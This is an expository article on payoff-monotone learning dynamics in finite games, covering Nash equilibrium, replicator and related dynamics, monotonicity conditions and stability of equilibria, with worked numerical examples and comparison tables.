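# Payoff-monotone learning and convergence to Nash equilibrium in finite games

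## Games, equilibrium and three ways to measure play

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. Its most widely used prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no participant can gain by being the only one to change. The theory of learning in games studies how people, animals or programs might reach such a pattern through experience, without working it out in advance. Many of its models assume that an action with a higher current payoff becomes more common relative to one with a lower payoff. Whether this leads play to a Nash equilibrium depends on the game and on how "play" is defined.

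### Games, best responses and dominance

A finite game has finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. For two players a table holds all of this. Here is a version of the prisoner's dilemma from Nachbar (2023), *Game Theory Basics I*, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
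| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Payoffs represent everything a player cares about, so they include any generosity or spite. As Nachbar points out, an experimenter sets the prizes but cannot observe the payoffs, which are in the subjects' heads.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy is one that puts probability one on a single action. Players randomise independently, so the probability of a pair of actions is the product of the two probabilities. If row cooperates with probability 1/4 and column with probability 1/3, then both cooperate with probability 1/12, only column cooperates with probability 3/12, only row with probability 2/12, and both defect with probability 6/12. Row's expected payoff is the probability-weighted sum of its payoffs in the four cells, (4 × 1 + 6 × 3 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 6)/12, or about 2.33.

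A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the others are doing. One strategy strictly dominates another if its payoff is higher whatever the others do. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating here, since its payoff is 6 instead of 4 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so nobody uses a strictly dominated action. The only equilibrium of this game is for both players to defect. It is a strict equilibrium, which means that each player's strategy is their only best response.

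Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may use mixed strategies. Many games have several. In the game called battle of the sexes, two people want to coordinate but disagree about where:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |

The game has two strict equilibria, one where both players choose A and one where both choose B. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which row plays A with probability 4/9 and column plays A with probability 5/9. In the mixed equilibrium the players often choose different actions, and each expects a payoff of only about 4.4, well under the 8 they would get from coordinating on the action they like less.

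Weak dominance needs a different example. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never pays less and sometimes pays more. Take a firm deciding whether to enter a market (the row player) and an incumbent deciding whether to acquiesce or fight:

| | Acquiesce | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | 15, 15 | −1, −1 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 35 | 0, 35 |

Acquiescing weakly dominates fighting because it gives the incumbent 15 instead of −1 after entry, and the same 35 if nobody enters. "Enter, acquiesce" is a strict equilibrium. But if the incumbent acquiesces with probability *a*, the entrant's expected payoff from entering is 15*a* − (1 − *a*) = 16*a* − 1, which is zero or less whenever *a* is at most 1/16. So there are infinitely many other equilibria, in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight with probability at least 15/16. Many theorists find these implausible because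 they depend on a threat the incumbent would not want to carry out. Experience might not eliminate them, though, because an incumbent whose rival never enters gets 35 either way and so gets no evidence against fighting.

### Matching pennies

Two players each show heads or tails. Row wins if the pennies match and column wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
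| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the loser would always gain by switching. To find the mixed equilibrium, let *q* be the probability that column shows heads. Row then expects *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. If *q* > 1/2, row's only best response is heads, and column's only best response to that is tails. Then *q* would be 0, a contradiction. If *q* < 1/2, row shows tails, column responds with heads, and *q* would be 1, which is also a contradiction. Therefore *q* = 1/2. By the same reasoning with the roles exchanged, row also shows heads with probability 1/2.

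In matching pennies, heads, tails and every mixture of them earn zero against an opponent who plays each action with probability one half. A mixed strategy is a best response whenever all the actions it uses are best responses, so a player at the equilibrium has no payoff reason to keep to one half. The opponent's payoffs determine that probability. At a Nobel seminar recorded in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), John Harsanyi pointed out that each player has infinitely many best replies at a mixed equilibrium, which makes such equilibria potentially unstable. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) met the same difficulty in *Learning Mixed Equilibria* when they tried to model how people learn to mix. Players who maximise exactly will almost always choose a single action, and if they can break ties as they like, nothing guides them to the right proportions.

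### Three meanings of "the empirical distribution of play"

Suppose two people play matching pennies a thousand times and someone reports that their play has converged to equilibrium. That person could be referring to any of three quantities.

Current play is the probability that each player gives to each action at one moment or, in a large population, the share of people using each action. The time average is current play averaged separately for each player from the start to the present. A joint frequency is the fraction of rounds in which the players chose a particular combination of actions. For example, the joint frequency of heads-heads after *t* rounds is the number of rounds in which both players showed heads, divided by *t*.

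Terminology varies across papers. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, uses "empirical distribution" for the joint frequencies, while *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms* (2015) uses it for each player's own frequencies. In the 2015 paper, "weak" convergence means convergence of those frequencies and "strong" convergence means convergence of current play, so "convergence to equilibrium" may mean quite different things in two theorems.

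The measures also differ in practice, because an observer can count a player's actions but cannot see the probabilities behind them. Seeing a player choose heads once does not reveal how likely that choice was. Over many rounds, the share of heads approaches the average of the probabilities the player has used, which may be far from the current probability.

A short invented sequence separates all three. Let the players show heads-heads in the first round, tails-tails in the second, and so on in alternation. After any even number of rounds each player has shown heads exactly half the time, and both time averages equal the equilibrium. The joint frequencies do not:

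| Row, column | Alternating sequence | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Heads, tails | 0 | 1/4 |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 1/4 |
| Tails, tails | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Row wins every round, so column's average payoff is −1. The equilibrium payoff is 0, and column could average 0 against this record by always showing heads. Current play jumps from one pure pair to another and is never close to half and half. None of this is visible from the two separate tallies alone.

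Joint frequencies contain strictly more information than time averages. Summing the rows and columns of the joint table gives each player's own frequencies, but those frequencies don't generally determine the joint table. Nachbar notes that in a two-player game with two actions each, an arbitrary joint distribution takes three numbers to describe, while a pair of independent mixtures takes only two.

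Players can match the joint frequencies of equilibrium without playing the equilibrium. If they rotate through heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-tails and tails-heads, each pair occurs a quarter of the time and average payoffs are zero, as in equilibrium, but the next move is always predictable.

Correlation of this kind can arise from simple rules, without any coordination between the players. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which ties hurt both players. The two players take turns best-responding to each other, and play cycles through six pairs of actions, so current play never converges. Each player uses rock, paper and scissors each a third of the time, as the unique Nash equilibrium prescribes, but they never tie, whereas independent players would tie in a third of rounds. The joint frequencies converge to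 a correlated equilibrium, meaning that if a mediator drew a pair of actions from that distribution and privately told each player their part, neither would gain by disobeying.

Fudenberg and Kreps concluded from examples like these that convergence of each player's frequencies is the wrong test of whether people have learned to play a mixed equilibrium. They proposed requiring convergence of intended behaviour, meaning current play. Part of their case concerns games with more than two players. A third player might bet on whether the pennies will match in the alternating sequence above. A bettor who looks at the separate tallies and treats the other two players as independent will put the chance of a match at one half. But the pennies match every time, so the bettor can go on making a poor bet forever.

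Their criterion is demanding, and it is not the only useful one. The time average may be what matters to a regulator who cares about average prices, or to a biologist who has only long-run counts, but it does not show what players are doing now.

### Converging to a point, or only to a set

Play converges to a point if it gets and stays arbitrarily close to one particular equilibrium. It converges to the set of equilibria if its distance from the nearest equilibrium shrinks to zero. These are equivalent when a game has only one equilibrium. When equilibria form a continuum, play can approach the set and drift along it forever.

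Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives a small example. Column pays row the amount shown:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

If row plays top with probability *p*, row's expected payoffs against the three columns are *p*, 1 − *p* and 1/4. Column picks the smallest, so row can guarantee at most 1/4, and does so with any *p* from 1/4 to 3/4. All those values are equilibrium strategies. Fictitious play, in which each player best responds every round to the opponent's past frequencies, has long been known to bring time averages to the equilibrium set in zero-sum games. Moon proved that in a class of games that includes this one, the time average of a row player who starts with no prior beliefs never settles on a single value, however the players break ties. After *t* rounds, one more round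 can move a time average by at most about 1/*t*, so late in a long experiment the drift would be slow enough to look like convergence.

Definitions of convergence also differ in how much they require. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) start with a simple one, which requires current play to converge to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. When players randomise, the usual strong definition requires convergence with probability one. A much weaker one, which Talebi also lists, requires only that play lie in some target set in all but a small fraction of rounds, so play may keep leaving the set occasionally forever.

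### A few players, or a large population

In one of the theory's two recurring settings, the same few people play each other repeatedly. Fudenberg and Kreps use this setting and assume that players care only about the current round, a combination they call "fairly unsavory". A player who will face the same opponent again may have reason to give up something now to influence what that opponent does next, and most simple learning models omit this incentive.

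Short-sighted behaviour is easier to justify in large populations. Suppose there is one large population for the row role and one for the column role, and people are paired at random each round. Nobody can expect to influence a future opponent. The population state, the share of people using each action, acts as a mixed strategy even if no individual randomizes. For example, half the row population may always show heads and the other half always tails. In a symmetric game, where both roles have the same actions and payoffs, one population is enough. An action's payoff is its average against the current population. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, defines a Nash equilibrium of a single population as a state in which every action in use has a payoff at least as high as that of any other action.

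Random matching removes one of the problems with joint frequencies within a round, because pairs of actions occur in nearly the proportions that independent mixing would produce. The problem returns when data are pooled across rounds. If both populations play heads on Mondays and tails on Tuesdays, play is independent on each day, but the pooled record looks like the alternating sequence again. Frequencies across people on one day are therefore different evidence from frequencies across days for one pair of people, even when they are equal.

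Nash's doctoral thesis already interpreted equilibrium in terms of populations. Harold Kuhn remarked at the Nobel seminar that this "mass action" interpretation appears in none of Nash's other publications. Participants need not know the structure of the game or reason about it. One person is drawn at random from a large population for each position, and people accumulate "empirical information on the relative advantages of the various pure strategies". If the frequencies of the actions are stable, people will learn what each action earns and use only the best ones, so the frequencies form a Nash equilibrium.

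The argument is correct if frequencies are stable, but they may well not be while everyone is still adjusting to everyone else. The alternative is to suppose that players reason their way to equilibrium. Sandholm stresses that this requires them to understand the whole game and correctly anticipate how others will act. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm finds an equilibrium in every two-player game, even when given the full payoff table. According to Biggar and colleagues, economists commonly reply that the players "will eventually get there" anyway. Why would players who never compute an equilibrium end up at one?

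## Conditions that make better-paid actions grow

Perhaps players reach Nash equilibrium by doing more of whatever currently pays. Modeling this requires a rule for how fast each action gains or loses users, given the payoffs. Researchers have proposed many such rules. Sandholm points out that nobody can expect to know exactly which one people follow, so theorists try to prove results for whole classes of rules. The classes differ in how closely growth in an action's use has to follow payoffs.

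### The replicator dynamic

Taylor and Jonker introduced the best-known rule, the replicator dynamic, in 1978 as a model of natural selection. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of a population using action *i*, or one player's probability of choosing it. Let *F*ᵢ be the action's current payoff and *m* the average payoff in the population, weighted by shares. With a dot for the rate of change over time, the rule is

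*ẋ*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ(*F*ᵢ − *m*).

Dividing by *x*ᵢ gives the action's growth rate, meaning its proportional rate of change, which equals *F*ᵢ − *m*. The growth rate is also the rate of change of ln *x*ᵢ. Subtracting the growth rate of another action *j* therefore gives

d/d*t* ln(*x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ) = (*F*ᵢ − *m*) − (*F*ⱼ − *m*) = *F*ᵢ − *F*ⱼ.

The average payoff cancels, so the log ratio of two actions' shares changes at a rate equal to their payoff difference. Many proofs about learning in games start from this identity.

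Suppose 60% of a population use action A, 10% use B and 30% use C, and the actions currently pay 4, 3 and 0. The average payoff is 2.7, so the growth rates are 1.3, 0.3 and −2.7. For simplicity, suppose payoffs stay fixed for the next 0.1 units of time. The log ratio of A to B then rises by 0.1 × (4 − 3) = 0.1, which takes the ratio from 6 to about 6.63. The log ratio of A to C rises by 0.4, which takes that ratio from 2 to about 2.98. The new shares are about 67.3%, 10.1% and 22.6%.

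Payoffs in a game change as the shares change, but the identity holds at every moment, so its effects add up over time. The ratio of two actions' shares at time *t* equals the starting ratio multiplied by *e* to the power of the difference in their accumulated payoffs. The timing of those payoffs doesn't matter. An action that starts with a positive share always keeps one, though it may become tiny, and an action that nobody uses stays unused.

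When the row and column roles have separate populations, each population has its own equation. In matching pennies, let *p* be the share of heads in the row population and *q* the share in the column population. Row's log ratio of heads to tails changes at rate 4*q* − 2, and column's changes at rate 2 − 4*p*.

### Four conditions, from strict to loose

Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, compares a wide range of rules by writing them in one form:

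*ẋ*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ − average of *g*).

Here *g*ᵢ is a growth rate before normalisation. Subtracting the share-weighted average keeps the shares summing to one. Setting *g*ᵢ = *F*ᵢ gives the replicator dynamic. More generally, *g*ᵢ could be a function of *F*ᵢ. For example, if payoffs are amounts of food, the function could convert food into offspring.

Aggregate monotonicity is the strictest of the four conditions. It ranks mixtures of actions as well as single ones. If *v* and *w* are two sets of weights on the actions, it requires that

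Σ*v*ᵢ*F*ᵢ > Σ*w*ᵢ*F*ᵢ implies Σ*v*ᵢ*g*ᵢ > Σ*w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ.

Samuelson and Zhang (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*, showed that in two-player games this leaves only the replicator dynamic multiplied by a positive speed factor. The example above shows why. B has a payoff of 3, the same as a mixture with weight 3/4 on A and 1/4 on C. A mixture with slightly more weight on A has a higher payoff than B and must grow faster, while one with slightly less must grow more slowly. So B's growth rate must be three quarters of the way from C's to A's. The same argument applies to any three actions, so growth is a linear function of payoff. The slope is the speed factor, which may change as play changes.

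In a single population, a speed factor changes how fast play moves along its path but not the path. With two populations, the factors can differ, and the paths may then change too. John Maynard Smith's version of the replicator dynamic, for example, divides each population's growth rates by its average payoff. Sandholm notes that this version has different stability properties from the original in some games with several populations.

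A rule with *g*ᵢ = *F*ᵢ² fails the condition. A mixture of 70% A and 30% C pays 2.8, less than B's 3, but its growth rate is 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 against B's 9. The squared rule does satisfy convex monotonicity, which compares a mixture only with a single action:

Σ*v*ᵢ*F*ᵢ > *F*ⱼ implies Σ*v*ᵢ*g*ᵢ > *g*ⱼ.

If each action's growth rate is the square of its non-negative payoff, any mixture that pays more than *j* also grows faster than *j*, because an average of squares is at least as large as the square of the average. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, introduced this condition, called convex monotonicity, to determine which dynamics eliminate strictly dominated actions. If *g*ᵢ is an increasing function of *F*ᵢ alone, the rule is convex monotone exactly when the function is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward.

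The growth rate *g*ᵢ = ln(1 + *F*ᵢ) violates this condition. A mixture of 80% A and 20% C pays 3.2, more than B's 3, but grows at 0.8 × ln 5, or about 1.29, while B grows at ln 4, or about 1.39. Under this rule, each extra unit of payoff adds less growth, so an action with a middling payoff can grow faster than a higher-paying mixture of a very good action and a very bad one.

The logarithm appears whenever the replicator dynamic runs in separate rounds. The usual discrete version multiplies each share by (*C* + *F*ᵢ)/(*C* + *m*), where *C* represents success that does not depend on the game. Each round then changes the log ratio of two actions by ln(*C* + *F*ᵢ) − ln(*C* + *F*ⱼ), and with *C* = 1 this is the rule that failed above. As *C* grows, the steps shrink and the logarithm becomes nearly linear over the range of payoffs, so the discrete process comes close to the continuous one. A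 theorem proved in continuous time may therefore fail for the same rule in large steps, as Viossat shows for some results on dominated actions.

Payoff monotonicity drops mixtures altogether. For any two actions in use,

*g*ᵢ > *g*ⱼ if and only if *F*ᵢ > *F*ⱼ.

Any increasing function of payoff satisfies this condition, including the logarithm and, for non-negative payoffs, the square. The condition defines a payoff-monotone dynamic. Samuelson and Zhang call it monotonicity, while Nachbar calls it relative monotonicity in *"Evolutionary" selection dynamics in games* (1990).

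*Evolutionary Games in Economics* (Friedman, 1991) considers a linear dynamic that fails this condition. The rate of change of an action's share, *ẋ*ᵢ, is the action's payoff minus the simple average payoff of the actions in use, regardless of how many people use each. At the state above, the simple average is 7/3, and the shares of A, B and C change at rates of 1.67, 0.67 and −2.33. Dividing by the shares gives growth rates of about 2.8, 6.7 and −7.8. B has a lower payoff than A but grows more than twice as fast, because few people use it.

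This linear dynamic does meet a condition that Friedman calls order compatibility, under which the absolute changes *ẋ*ᵢ have the same order as the payoffs. The replicator dynamic may not meet it. If A paid 3 and B paid 4, the replicator dynamic would increase A's share at rate 0.48 and B's at only 0.18, even though B's growth rate would be higher. Viossat lists order compatibility as another name for payoff monotonicity, but the two conditions are the same only if order compatibility is defined by growth rates, a variant that Friedman also considers.

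Aggregate, convex and payoff monotonicity coincide when there are only two actions, because each then requires only that the better-paid action have the higher growth rate. Differences in speed still matter in games like matching pennies, where two populations react to each other.

The loosest of the four conditions looks at all the actions together. Positive correlation requires that whenever play is moving,

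Σ*ẋ*ᵢ*F*ᵢ > 0.

Because the changes in share add up to zero, this sum has the same sign as the covariance between changes in share and payoffs, with every action counted equally. It also equals the rate at which the average payoff would rise if each action's payoff stayed fixed. In a game these payoffs don't stay fixed, so the actual average may fall. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, the average payoff under the replicator dynamic falls from near 4 towards 1 as defection spreads.

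Friedman's version of the condition, weak compatibility, imposes the same inequality on each population. It also forbids unused actions from reappearing and requires play to stop changing exactly when all the actions in use have equal payoffs. Sandholm's version keeps only the inequality, so it allows many more rules.

Every payoff-monotone dynamic satisfies positive correlation. Substituting the general form of *ẋ*ᵢ into the sum and rearranging gives

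Σ*ẋ*ᵢ*F*ᵢ = ½ΣΣ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ(*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ)(*F*ᵢ − *F*ⱼ).

Under payoff monotonicity, the two brackets always have the same sign, so no term is negative, and the total is zero only if all actions in use have the same payoff. For the replicator dynamic, the total is the share-weighted variance of payoffs, which is 3.21 in the example.

Even this weak condition excludes some reasonable-looking behaviour. Friedman discusses a migration model by James Friedman and Robert Rosenthal in which members of two populations each choose between two actions. The first action pays 4 against the second, the second pays 12 against the first, and each pays nothing against itself. People abandon an action at a rate equal to 12 minus its payoff and move to the other one. At the mixed Nash equilibrium, a quarter of each population use the first action and everyone earns 3, so users leave both actions at a rate of 9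 per person. But three times as many people use the second action, so more people leave it than join it. Play drifts away from the equilibrium and settles with about 42% on the first action, even though the second pays more than twice as much there.

### Imitation, reinforcement and exponential weights

Imitation can produce the replicator dynamic in a population whose members know very little. Suppose that each person occasionally meets another at random and decides whether to copy them. The probability of copying could depend on payoffs in at least three ways:

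- It could be proportional to the other person's payoff advantage, and zero if there is none.
- It could fall with one's own payoff, in proportion to *K* − *F*ᵢ for some large constant *K*.
- It could rise with the other person's payoff, in proportion to *K* + *F*ⱼ.

People who follow the *K* − *F*ᵢ rule consider only their own payoff, and those who follow the *K* + *F*ⱼ rule consider only the other person's, but all three rules have the same effect on the population. Users of *i* meet users of *j* at a rate proportional to *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and the reverse meetings are just as common, so the net flow from *j* to *i* under each rule is *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ(*F*ᵢ − *F*ⱼ), apart from a constant that sets the speed. Summing over *j* gives *x*ᵢ(*F*ᵢ − *m*), the replicator dynamic.

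The *K* − *F*ᵢ rule behaves so differently from the migration model because it involves imitation. In both, people leave an action because its payoff is too low. Under imitation, a popular action also attracts more copiers, which offsets the larger number of people leaving it.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) describe a broader result in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Imitation Dynamics*. If people still meet one random person at a time, and the tendency to copy, minus the tendency to copy in the other direction, is higher for better-paid actions, the result is always a payoff-monotone dynamic. Every payoff-monotone dynamic can also arise this way. They regard this as partly an accident of history, since the standard model of imitation began as a model of reproduction, in which an action spreads in proportion to how many already use it.

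People might instead observe several others before choosing an action to copy. Suppose someone meets three others, lists the different actions they use, and picks one from the list at random. In a two-action population, an action with a 10% share is then picked 13.6% of the time. If both actions pay the same and people copy at a constant rate, the rare action gains users until the shares are equal. It would still gain at first if it paid slightly less, which violates positive correlation. Mertikopoulos and Viossat also construct rules of this kind in which people compare payoffs before switching. Those rules satisfy a version of positive correlation but still aren't payoff-monotone. Knowing that people imitate success is therefore not enough to justify assuming payoff monotonicity, which also depends on how they come across the actions they might copy.

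These equations describe average movement. In a finite population, chance affects who meets whom and who switches. Sandholm states the standard approximation theorem that, over any fixed stretch of time, a large enough population stays close to the solution of the equation with probability near one. The theorem does not extend to an infinite horizon, so a result about the equation's long-run behavior may not hold for a finite population.

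A single player can behave similarly by repeating rewarded actions. In 1997, Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin linked the replicator dynamic to a reinforcement rule from psychology. After choosing an action and receiving a payoff *u* between 0 and 1, the player moves all probabilities a fraction *u* of the way towards certainty on that action. In the earlier example, with payoffs scaled down to 0.4, 0.3 and 0, choosing A raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.76. Choosing B lowers A's probability to 0.42, and choosing C changes nothing. The expected change in A's probability is 0.6 × 0.16 − 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.078, which matches the replicator formula for the scaled payoffs. Individual steps can go in the opposite direction to the expected change, so the link holds for expected movement, and for actual play over limited periods when the steps are small.

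Hopkins (1995), in *Learning, Matching and Aggregation*, repeats Börgers and Sarin's warning that a whole population of such learners need not follow the replicator dynamic. For example, if half of them always choose A and half always choose B, nobody changes, whatever the payoffs.

Exponential weighting requires more information than reinforcement learning, because the player has to know what every action would have earned, not only the payoff received. The player gives each action a weight, multiplies it every round by *e* to the power of η*F*ᵢ, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the weights. The number η sets how strongly the player reacts to payoffs. The log ratio of two actions' probabilities changes by exactly η(*F*ᵢ − *F*ⱼ) per round, which is the replicator identity in discrete steps, without the distortion from the logarithm described above. With η = 0.1, one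 round produces the shares of 67.3%, 10.1% and 22.6% calculated earlier.

Hopkins studies people who also keep a running total for every action but always choose the one with the highest total. This is fictitious play, and a single player following it jumps abruptly between actions. In a large population with smoothly varied beliefs, the jumps blend into

*ẋ*ᵢ = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ(*F*ᵢ − *F*ⱼ),

where *d*ᵢⱼ measures how many people are on the verge of switching between *i* and *j*. If *d*ᵢⱼ happens to equal *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, this is the replicator dynamic, and if it is the same for every pair, it is Friedman's linear dynamic. In general it satisfies positive correlation without being payoff-monotone, because the number of people close to switching may have little to do with how many already use an action.

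### Rules that can revive an unused action

A pure imitator can never adopt an action that nobody uses, and a reinforcement learner never tries an action to which it assigns probability zero. Three other rules allow players to start using such actions.

Under the best-response dynamic, people revise at a constant rate and always switch to an action that is currently best. If *b* is a pure or mixed best response to current play *x*, then *ẋ* = *b* − *x*. The rule requires people to know exactly which action is best, and a tiny change in payoffs can redirect everyone who revises. When several actions tie for best, play may follow more than one path.

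The Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic compares actions with the average payoff. Someone who revises picks an action at random from the full list and adopts it with a probability proportional to its excess over the average, if it has any. Writing [*z*]₊ for *z* when positive and 0 otherwise, the rule is

*ẋ*ᵢ = [*F*ᵢ − *m*]₊ − *x*ᵢ Σ[*F*ₖ − *m*]₊.

Nash used a discrete relative of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic in 1951 to prove that equilibria exist. *Excess Payoff Dynamics and Other Well-Behaved Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2005) shows that the process is smooth only because people revise less often as the possible gains shrink. With a fixed revision rate, choices would jump whenever an action's payoff crossed the average. The rule also assumes that people know the average payoff, which they could seldom find out for themselves.

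Pairwise comparison dynamics require less. Someone picks an alternative from the list and considers switching only if it pays more than their current action. The simplest case is the Smith dynamic, which M. J. Smith introduced in 1984 to model drivers choosing routes:

*ẋ*ᵢ = Σ *x*ⱼ[*F*ᵢ − *F*ⱼ]₊ − *x*ᵢ Σ[*F*ⱼ − *F*ᵢ]₊.

Under both the Smith dynamic and proportional imitation, a player who considers a better-paid action switches to it with probability proportional to its payoff advantage. The two rules differ only in how the player finds that action. An imitator finds it by meeting someone who uses it, so rare actions seldom come up. Under the Smith dynamic, every action is equally likely to come up, so the flow into a rare action can be large relative to its current share.

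All three rules satisfy positive correlation, but none is payoff-monotone, as the growth rates at the earlier state show. Each rule has its own unit of time, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Rule | A (60%, pays 4) | B (10%, pays 3) | C (30%, pays 0) | Σ*ẋ*ᵢ*F*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 1.30 | 0.30 | −2.70 | 3.21 |
| Best response | 0.67 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.30 |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | 0.57 | 1.40 | −1.60 | 1.78 |
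| Smith | 2.17 | 8.00 | −7.00 | 7.60 |

Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash and Smith dynamics, B grows faster than A although its payoff is lower. Mertikopoulos and Viossat trace this to two properties in combination. If a best response that nobody uses starts to gain users, its growth rate is infinite, because its share starts from zero. If the rule also responds continuously to payoffs and shares, then a rare action that is almost the best must have a very high growth rate, and it can grow faster than a slightly better action that many people already use.

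The best-response dynamic violates payoff monotonicity less severely. It never gives a worse action a higher growth rate than a better one, but it gives B and C the same growth rate even though B has the higher payoff. In the table below, "weakly" means that the condition holds if such ties are allowed. The entries are for games with three or more actions and non-negative payoffs.

| Rule | Aggregate monotone | Convex monotone | Payoff-monotone | Positive correlation | Can revive unused actions |
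|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Growth from squared payoff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Growth from ln(1 + payoff) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Friedman's linear dynamic | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Best response | No | Weakly | Weakly | Yes | Yes |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smith | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Migration without imitation | No | No | No | No | Yes |

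## Where play can settle, and which actions survive

If play follows a payoff-monotone dynamic, starts with every action in use and converges, then its limit is a Nash equilibrium. An action that another action strictly dominates disappears even if play never converges. Both proofs track the log ratio of two actions' shares.

### Why the limit must be a Nash equilibrium

Assume that growth rates change continuously with play and have the same order as payoffs, even for actions that nobody uses. An unused action's growth rate is the rate it would have if a few people adopted it. The proof is by contradiction.

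1. Suppose the limit is not a Nash equilibrium. Then some player uses an action *i* there although another action *j* pays more.
2. By payoff monotonicity, *j* has a higher growth rate than *i* at the limit. Call the difference 2*c*.
3. Because growth rates are continuous, the difference is at least *c* at every state close enough to the limit. Play converges, so from some time on it stays that close.
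4. From that time on, ln(*x*ⱼ/*x*ᵢ) rises at a rate of at least *c*, so the ratio *x*ⱼ/*x*ᵢ grows without bound.
5. Since *x*ⱼ cannot exceed 1, *x*ᵢ must fall to zero. But *i* was in use at the limit, which is a contradiction.

Sandholm traces the result to papers by Bomze in 1986 and Nachbar in 1990.

The starting point matters in step 4, which requires *x*ⱼ to be positive. Under payoff-monotone dynamics, an unused action stays unused however high its payoff would be. A population in which everyone cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma therefore never changes, even though cooperating is not a Nash equilibrium.

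The proof also requires players to keep adjusting at a reasonable speed. Viossat considers learning in rounds with steps that shrink over time, and requires the step sizes to add up to infinity for a related result on dominated actions. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet this condition, but steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on have a finite sum, so a learner who uses them can stop almost anywhere.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that play converges. In matching pennies, for example, the replicator dynamic circles the equilibrium forever.

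### Stable rest points and strict equilibria

A rest point is a state from which play doesn't move. Under a payoff-monotone dynamic, play rests whenever the actions each player uses all have the same payoff. Every state in which each player uses only one action meets this condition, so many rest points are not equilibria. Stability is more informative. A rest point is stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, play that starts close enough converges to it.

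Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. At a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, some action *j* pays more than some action *i* that is in use. If play starts nearby with every action in use, however close it starts, *x*ⱼ/*x*ᵢ grows exponentially while play stays nearby, so play must eventually leave.

Play can take a long time to move away from a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamic, in a single population playing the prisoner's dilemma, the log ratio of defectors to cooperators rises at a rate of 1 plus the share of cooperators. If one person in a million defects at the start, defectors need about 7.1 units of time to reach half the population, and they make up less than 1% for the first 4.6 units. Someone who watched only that early period could easily conclude that cooperation was stable.

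Strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under payoff-monotone dynamics. At a strict equilibrium, each player's action has a strictly higher payoff than any alternative. By continuity, this remains true as long as every player's equilibrium action has a share above some threshold, say 95%. In that region, the equilibrium actions have the highest growth rates, so their shares rise and play cannot leave. The ratio of any other action's share to the equilibrium action's share shrinks at least exponentially.

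The region can be large. In the battle of the sexes from the first section, let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that row and column play A. A gives row a higher payoff than B if *q* > 5/9, and gives column a higher payoff than B if *p* > 4/9. If both inequalities hold at the start, both probabilities keep rising, and every payoff-monotone dynamic ends with both players choosing A. If both are reversed, every such dynamic ends with both choosing B. The outcome can depend on the particular rule only when one inequality holds and the other doesn't.

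Strict equilibria also attract nearby play under many rules that are not payoff-monotone, including the Smith and Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. Sandholm shows this using a different measure of distance, which is how much a person would lose by copying the population's current mixture instead of playing the equilibrium action if everyone else were at the equilibrium. This loss falls steadily near a strict equilibrium.

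### Mixed equilibria with separate populations

With a separate population for each player, strict equilibria are the only asymptotically stable points of the replicator dynamic. Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics (2013), in *Refined best reply correspondence and dynamics*, credit this result to Ritzberger and Weibull (1995).

An equilibrium in which all actions are in use cannot be asymptotically stable, because the dynamic preserves volume. If it were, a small cloud of starting points around it would contract towards it, and the cloud's volume would shrink to zero. To show that volume is preserved, we fix a reference action for each player and describe play by the log ratio of every other action's share to the reference action's share. Each log ratio changes at a rate equal to a payoff difference, and with separate populations that difference depends only on what the *other* players do. Changing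 a log ratio therefore has no effect on its own rate of change. The rate at which a flow expands or contracts volume is the sum of these own effects, which is zero here, so the cloud can change shape but not volume in these coordinates.

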